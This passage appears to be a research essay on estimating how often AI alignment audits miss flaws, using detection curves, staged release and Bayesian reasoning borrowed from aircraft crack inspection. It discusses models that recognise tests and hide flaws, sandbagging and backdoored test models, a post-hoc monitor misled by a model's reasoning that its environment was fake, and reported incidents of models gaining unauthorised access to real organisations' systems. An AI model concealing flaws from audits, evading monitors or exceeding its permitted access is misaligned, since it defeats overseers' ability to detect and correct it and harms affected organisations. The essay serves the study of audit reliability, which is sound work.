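Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate did not change significantly as the audits became more realistic. The model may not adjust this behaviour when it suspects a test. But the judge could identify the audit in two-thirds of pairs, and Kissane and colleagues suggest that some models might change their behaviour only when they are more than 99% sure which setting they are in. The sample was also small. If the cheating rate were about 30%, two groups of 50 audits would have to differ by at least about 18 percentage points for the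 difference to be statistically significant. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the error bars were wide.

The study had no planted flaws, so it can't show whether realism improves detection. A rough calculation can show how much is at stake in a bad case. An audit of 2,100 conversations with a perfect grader has an a90 of 0.11%. Suppose a model shows its flaw in every conversation that looks sufficiently real to it and in no others, and is cautious enough that the flaw appears in only 0.11% of audit conversations. Let A be the chance that the model rates a random audit conversation as more test-like than a random real one. If these ratings are normally distributed with the same spread in both settings, then:

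rate in real use = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(A) − 3.06)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, and 0.11% of a normal distribution lies more than 3.06 standard deviations below its average. For Petri's audits, the share of pairs the judge got right can stand in for A.

| Source of the value of A | A | a90 as a share of real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.11% |
| Petri's coding audits with real materials | 0.67 | 0.7% |
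| Lowest-scoring models in *EvalDetectBench* | 0.76 | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in *EvalDetectBench* | 0.89 | 9% |
| Petri's ordinary coding audits | 0.95 | 25% |

For a model that exploits every difference it can see, the real materials would reduce a90 from 25% to 0.7%, so they could be worthwhile even though they made no clear difference to Sonnet 4.5. The table shows only the rough scale of the problem, because the values depend heavily on the tails of the assumed distributions and the two studies used different transcripts and questions.

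### Putting concealment into the trial

Experimenters can also train test models to conceal their flaws. *AuditBench* trained its models not to confess, but they still show their flaws when triggered. The sandbagging models and Kane and colleagues' test models respond to a single cue that the experimenters chose, whereas a model that recognises tests on its own could respond to any difference between an audit and real use. A harder trial would use many cues and keep them secret from the auditors.

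Building the test models from the model that the developer wants to audit would also help, since they should then be about as good as that model at recognising tests. But how readily they act on that recognition would still depend on how the experimenters trained them.

The analysis can treat concealment as a second variable beside flaw size, measured by how many times more often the flaw appears in real use than in an audit. If the sentence about a benchmark stands in for an audit, this ratio is 34/7, or about 4.9, for Fable 5.2 and about 1.1 for Fable 5.1. In the invented trial of 60 models, a90 was 3% of conversations. If concealment only makes a flaw rarer during the audit, a ratio of 4.9 raises a90 to about 15%. A ratio of 50 would raise it to 150%, so the audit could not reliably find even a flaw that appears in every real conversation.

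This gives a way to test the earlier formula, which subtracts b₂ × concealment from b₁ × log₁₀(overall rate). If concealment is the logarithm of the ratio, b₂ should equal b₁ for an audit that samples conversations, because a flaw that appears a tenth as often during the audit is as hard to find as one that is a tenth as common overall. For a white-box tool that detects a flaw whether or not the model shows it, b₂ should be close to zero.

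Nobody can measure the ratio for an undiscovered flaw in a new model. Even for a known flaw, a high ratio doesn't prove concealment, because an unrealistic test environment can also produce one, as probably happened with calculator hacking. A developer should therefore report a90 for the family of test models that conceals its flaws best. If detection in that family never reaches 90%, the developer should report that no a90 exists.

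### Tools that do not wait for misbehaviour

Some tools work even if the model doesn't misbehave during the audit. Limited-parameter finetuning is one, but the auditor must first guess correctly which misbehaviour to look for.

Auditors can also try to suppress a model's recognition of the test by altering its activations. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that part of the system card, the model became more willing to cooperate with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. Its rates of misbehaviour stayed below those of two earlier models tested without suppression. This is some evidence against a large hidden problem, but only if the suppression worked. Altering activations can change behaviour for unrelated reasons, so a trial should apply the same alteration to clean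 controls.

A trial can test whether a tool detects flaws even when a model doesn't misbehave by including flawed models that behave perfectly throughout the audit. A method that relies on observed misbehaviour should flag these models no more often than it flags clean controls with similar training. If a white-box tool flags them much more often, it is detecting something other than behaviour.

### Concealment that nobody can build

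All these replies depend on test models that someone knows how to make. If the best-concealed family in a trial shows its flaws ten times less often in audits than in real use, the trial provides no direct evidence about a model that shows them 1,000 times less often. Extending the fitted line that far assumes that stronger concealment works in the same way, but a more capable model might notice differences between audits and real use that the experimenters didn't think of. Trials may also leave out some kinds of flaw altogether. For example, nobody has shown how to train a realistic test model that pursues a harmful goal over months and waits for a good opportunity, so there is no detection curve for that flaw at any size.

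A trial can also go out of date quickly. peralice published the Fable 5.2 result four days after a post about how models often keep cheating in obvious tests. Test models built from Fable 5.1 would probably have shown little of this sensitivity to being tested unless the experimenters had trained it in, but the next release, Fable 5.2, was different.

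## What a clean audit result supports

When an audit finds no flaw, a developer still has to decide how widely to release the model and how closely to watch it. Aircraft engineers make a similar decision after every clean inspection by assuming that a crack is present.

### Designing for the crack that inspectors missed

Engineers call this approach damage tolerance. According to AFGROW's *Damage Size Characterizations*, the calculation for a new aircraft assumes that every critical location has the largest crack the final factory inspection could have missed. After each later inspection, the assumed crack becomes the largest one that inspection could have missed.

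AFGROW's *Intact Structure Primary Damage Assumption* lists the starting crack sizes in US military guidance. At a hole, designers assume a crack of 0.05 inches (1.3 mm), the a90/95 of eddy-current inspection in laboratory trials with the fastener removed. Away from holes, they assume a surface crack 0.25 inches long and 0.125 inches deep. A manufacturer can use a smaller size for some structures if it shows it can eliminate all larger cracks.

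The assumed crack size determines how often the aircraft needs inspecting. Suppose a missed crack of 6 mm would take 8,000 flights to reach a critical length. Engineers would schedule the next inspection after half that many flights, 4,000, when the crack is longer and easier to find but not yet dangerous. If a better inspection method let them assume a missed crack of only 3 mm, which takes 12,000 flights to become critical, they could wait 6,000 flights. Some structures also have to last two service lifetimes without repair. AFGROW's *Slow Crack Growth Structure* explains that this factor of two covers several uncertainties, including the reliability of inspection.

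### Releasing a model in stages

The more an AI model is used, the more times a flaw in it appears, so a developer can set a limit on occurrences instead of a critical crack length. The flaw itself doesn't grow as a crack does, because using the model doesn't change its weights.

Suppose an audit has an a90/95 of 0.1% of conversations, and the developer could tolerate 20 occurrences of a flaw. The developer would assume that a flaw of that size is present and limit the first stage of release to 20 / 0.001 = 20,000 conversations. If monitors recognise half of all occurrences, this stage is also a new inspection, with an a90 of 0.023% by the earlier counting formula. If the monitors find nothing, the developer can assume a flaw of 0.023% and allow about 87,000 conversations in the next stage. After each clean stage, the next can be about 4.3 times as large. A cautious developer could halve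 every stage, as engineers halve the time between inspections.

The schedule does not work for flaws that could cause a catastrophe in a single conversation. If the developer would accept at most a 1% chance of one occurrence, the first stage could have only ten conversations. The developer would then have to limit what the model can do, for example by withholding internet access or requiring a person to approve its actions. The schedule also assumes that each stage resembles the last, so a new tool or group of users can invalidate it.

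The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it more widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviours appeared only later, during monitored use.

A model should also be audited again after any change, rather than on a fixed schedule. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Fixed intervals suit inspections for cracks that grow steadily, but a single training run can introduce a flaw in a model.

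An audit that compares two versions of a model has to be sensitive enough to detect a change between them. Anthropic trained two versions of Claude Mythos 5. Only the first had training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting failure instead of getting round a legitimate obstacle. The second did slightly worse in alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation seen between past training runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it for release. The company now believes that removing those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. A comparison of two versions therefore needs its own detection curve to show how large a regression it can reliably distinguish from ordinary variation.

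### The probability of a flaw after a clean audit

The staged schedule assumes that a flaw is present. To estimate how likely that is, the developer needs three numbers: the probability of a flaw before the audit (q), the probability of detection (POD) and the false alarm rate (f). Bayes' rule then gives:

probability of a flaw after a clean audit = q(1 − POD) / [q(1 − POD) + (1 − q)(1 − f)]

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have a flaw, so q is 5%, and the audit has a false alarm rate of 10%. It clears 855 of the 950 models without a flaw. If POD is 90%, it also clears 5 of the 50 flawed models, so about 0.6% of the 860 cleared models are flawed. If POD is 37%, the lower bound from catching three saboteurs out of three, it clears 31.5 flawed models on average, and about 3.6% of cleared models are flawed. A clean result therefore reduces the probability of a flaw by almost nine-tenths when POD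 is 90%, but by less than a third when POD is 37%.

| Probability before the audit | After a clean audit, POD 90% | After a clean audit, POD 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 15% |
| 50% | 10% | 41% |

Nobody knows how many released models have serious flaws, so there is no good data for the first column. But people who disagree about that number can still agree on how much a clean result changes the odds of a flaw. It multiplies them by (1 − POD) / (1 − f), which is 0.11 for the first audit and 0.70 for the second. If POD is no higher than the false alarm rate f, a clean result does not lower those odds.

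Because the probability of detection (POD) depends on a flaw's size, a clean result makes large flaws much less likely but may hardly affect the chance of small ones. Suppose the initial 5% chance of a flaw consists of a 1% chance of one that appears in 10% of conversations, a 2% chance of one in 1% of conversations, and a 2% chance of one in 0.1%. If the audit detects these flaws 95%, 60% and 15% of the time, and wrongly flags 10% of flawless models, a clean result lowers the total chance of a flaw to 2.9%. The chance of the largest flaw falls from 1% to 0.06%, but the chance of the smallest falls only from 2% to 1.9%. If the model has a flaw, it is now probably a small one, which supports engineers' practice of designing for the cracks that an inspection tends to miss.

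### When a second audit misses the same flaws

A second clean audit helps most if it can find what the first one missed. Suppose both audits have a probability of detection (POD) of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the initial probability of a flaw is 5%, and false alarms in the two audits are independent.

| Share of the first audit's misses that the second finds | Flaws that both miss | Probability of a flaw after two clean audits |
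|---|---|---|
| 90% (independent misses) | 1% | 0.06% |
| 63% | 3.7% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.32% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.58% |

In the last row, the second audit adds no evidence, because it flags the remaining flawed models no more often than it flags clean ones. The 63% row corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between the two audits' results, about the same as between two people's results in the study of sabotaged research records. At that correlation, the remaining risk is nearly four times what the developer would calculate by assuming the audits are independent.

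The second audit should therefore use a different method or different people. A trial can measure the overlap directly if both audits examine the same test models.

### Correcting for failures that nobody found

Developers may also want to know what share of a model's failures they have corrected. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* defines true alignment as C / (C + U), where C is the number of failures that developers have found and corrected, and U is the number still hidden. If an audit finds only X of the hidden failures, the audited figure is C / (C + X), the upper limit mentioned earlier.

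The correction divides X by p, the probability of finding each hidden failure:

corrected alignment = C / (C + X / p)

Suppose developers have fixed 90 failures and an audit finds five more. The audited figure is 90 / 95, or 95%. If the audit finds half of all hidden failures, there were probably about ten, and the corrected figure is 90%. The paper recommends measuring p, the share of hidden failures an audit finds, on planted failures of each kind and reporting both figures. It also warns that planted failures may be easier to find than natural ones. If the audit finds half of the planted failures but only a quarter of the natural ones, there were probably about 20 hidden failures, and the true figure is closer to 82%.

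The correction doesn't help with a clean audit, because when X is zero the formula gives 100% alignment even if the audit would miss almost every failure. The developer needs an upper bound on the number of hidden failures. If the audit finds each failure independently with probability p, it misses all U of them with probability (1 − p)ᵁ. With p at 50%, a clean result rules out five or more hidden failures with 95% confidence, so alignment is at least 90 / 94, or 96%. With p at 10%, as many as 28 could remain, and alignment could be as low as 76%.

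### How developers use audits as evidence

In its sabotage risk reports, Anthropic assesses whether its models might undermine the company's work or contribute to a catastrophe. In the pilot report, published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible".

In the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic treats its audit as enough to rule out dangerous, coherent misaligned goals "with high but not perfect confidence". It assumes the model may still have rare flaws that appear only in unfamiliar situations, and expects deliberately planted backdoors to be especially hard to catch. This approach is close to damage tolerance, but the report doesn't give a rate for the rare flaws. Under the earlier schedule, the first stage would be limited to 20,000 conversations if a flaw appeared in 1 in 1,000 conversations, and to 200 million if it appeared in 1 in 10 million.

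Anthropic tried to test whether Opus 4.6 could plan to misbehave so rarely that testing would miss it, but often enough that it would happen in a large deployment. The researchers couldn't get the model to perform the task properly and had no confidence in the results. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the evidence was generally clearly represented but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

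The saboteur trial by Treutlein and colleagues hints at the size of flaw such an audit can find. The auditing agent found sabotage even in models that blatantly sabotaged less than 1% of users' coding tasks in a separate test. But these models sabotaged Anthropic's own work more often, and the trial included too few models to estimate a90.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results for 320 audits per model, with error bars. Such error bars show the uncertainty in how often audits record a behaviour. For example, if 32 of 320 audits recorded deception, the rate would be 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 14%. More audits would narrow the interval, but they wouldn't show how often the grader overlooks deception or which situations the audits leave out.

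If none of the 320 audits recorded any deception, the upper bound on the rate would be about 0.9% of audits, assuming a perfect grader. A grader that could never recognise deception would give the same result and the same bound. To measure the chance of missing a flaw, Reflection AI would have to run the same audits on models with known flaws.

### Checking audits against later discoveries

Later discoveries can show what an inspection missed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a July 2026 review of 141,006 hacking exercise runs, which looked for cases in which a model had reached the real internet. Anthropic found three incidents of unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions, so the absence of complaints would have been poor evidence that nothing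 had happened.

The review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. An AI agent had searched for the relevant transcripts and overlooked a set from runs with internet access, so even a perfect review of the 141,006 runs would not have found the incident. Anthropic discovered the set in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Finding three of the four known incidents suggests a detection rate of 75%, but the true rate could be lower if other incidents remain undiscovered.

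Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them for review by Claude. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding four out of four supports a detection rate of at least 47%, with 95% confidence. At a 47% rate, the search would miss a single further incident 53% of the time. If there were two, it would miss both 28% of the time. Even 47% may be too high for unfamiliar incidents, because the researchers knew about these four when they designed the search.

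Audits before release had also given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Anthropic had never run a test in which a hacking exercise gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted scope. When it later simulated such exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The figure is hard to interpret, because the auditing agent was trying to provoke misbehaviour and the model always reasoned that at least part of the situation was fake. But it suggests that audits can miss a flaw with a very high expression rate if they never include its trigger.

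Monitoring would not necessarily have caught what auditing missed. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in its incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic's newer live monitors, built to block attempts to escape a test environment, reliably caught the behaviour.

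In a later system card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents. A detection curve would have let the company calculate how much a clean audit should have lowered its estimate of that risk.

### What an audit report should include

A developer could summarise a clean audit as follows. The entries are invented.

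| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model | Release candidate 3, with web search and coding tools |
| Procedure | 10,000 simulated conversations; one auditing agent; two people for 40 hours each, with access to the weights |
| Situations left out | Tasks with no permitted solution; conversations of more than 200 turns |
| Detection | a90 of 0.05% and a90/95 of 0.1% of conversations, from 60 flawed test models |
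| Hardest case | a90/95 of 2% for the test models that best conceal their flaws |
| False alarms | 4 of 180 clean controls, so probably at most 5% |
| Result | Two alarms, both due to harmless quirks; no confirmed flaw |
| Assumed flaw | A concealed flaw in 2% of conversations |
| Limits on release | 1,000 monitored conversations in the first stage, for a tolerance of 20 occurrences |
| Reasons to repeat the audit | Further training, new tools or a new group of users |
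| Earlier misses | Two flaws that users found in previous models after clean audits, with their estimated rates |

The a90/95 for the hardest case matters most here. If the developer had used the general a90/95 of 0.1%, it could have made the first stage 20 times as long, but a well-concealed flaw could then have appeared 400 times instead of 20.

A developer that hasn't run a detection trial can still complete many of these lines and write "not measured" for detection and false alarms. It should not then turn a clean result into a probability that the model is safe. Recording earlier misses takes little effort, and if several developers did it, they would build the record of naturally arising flaws that trials with planted flaws lack.
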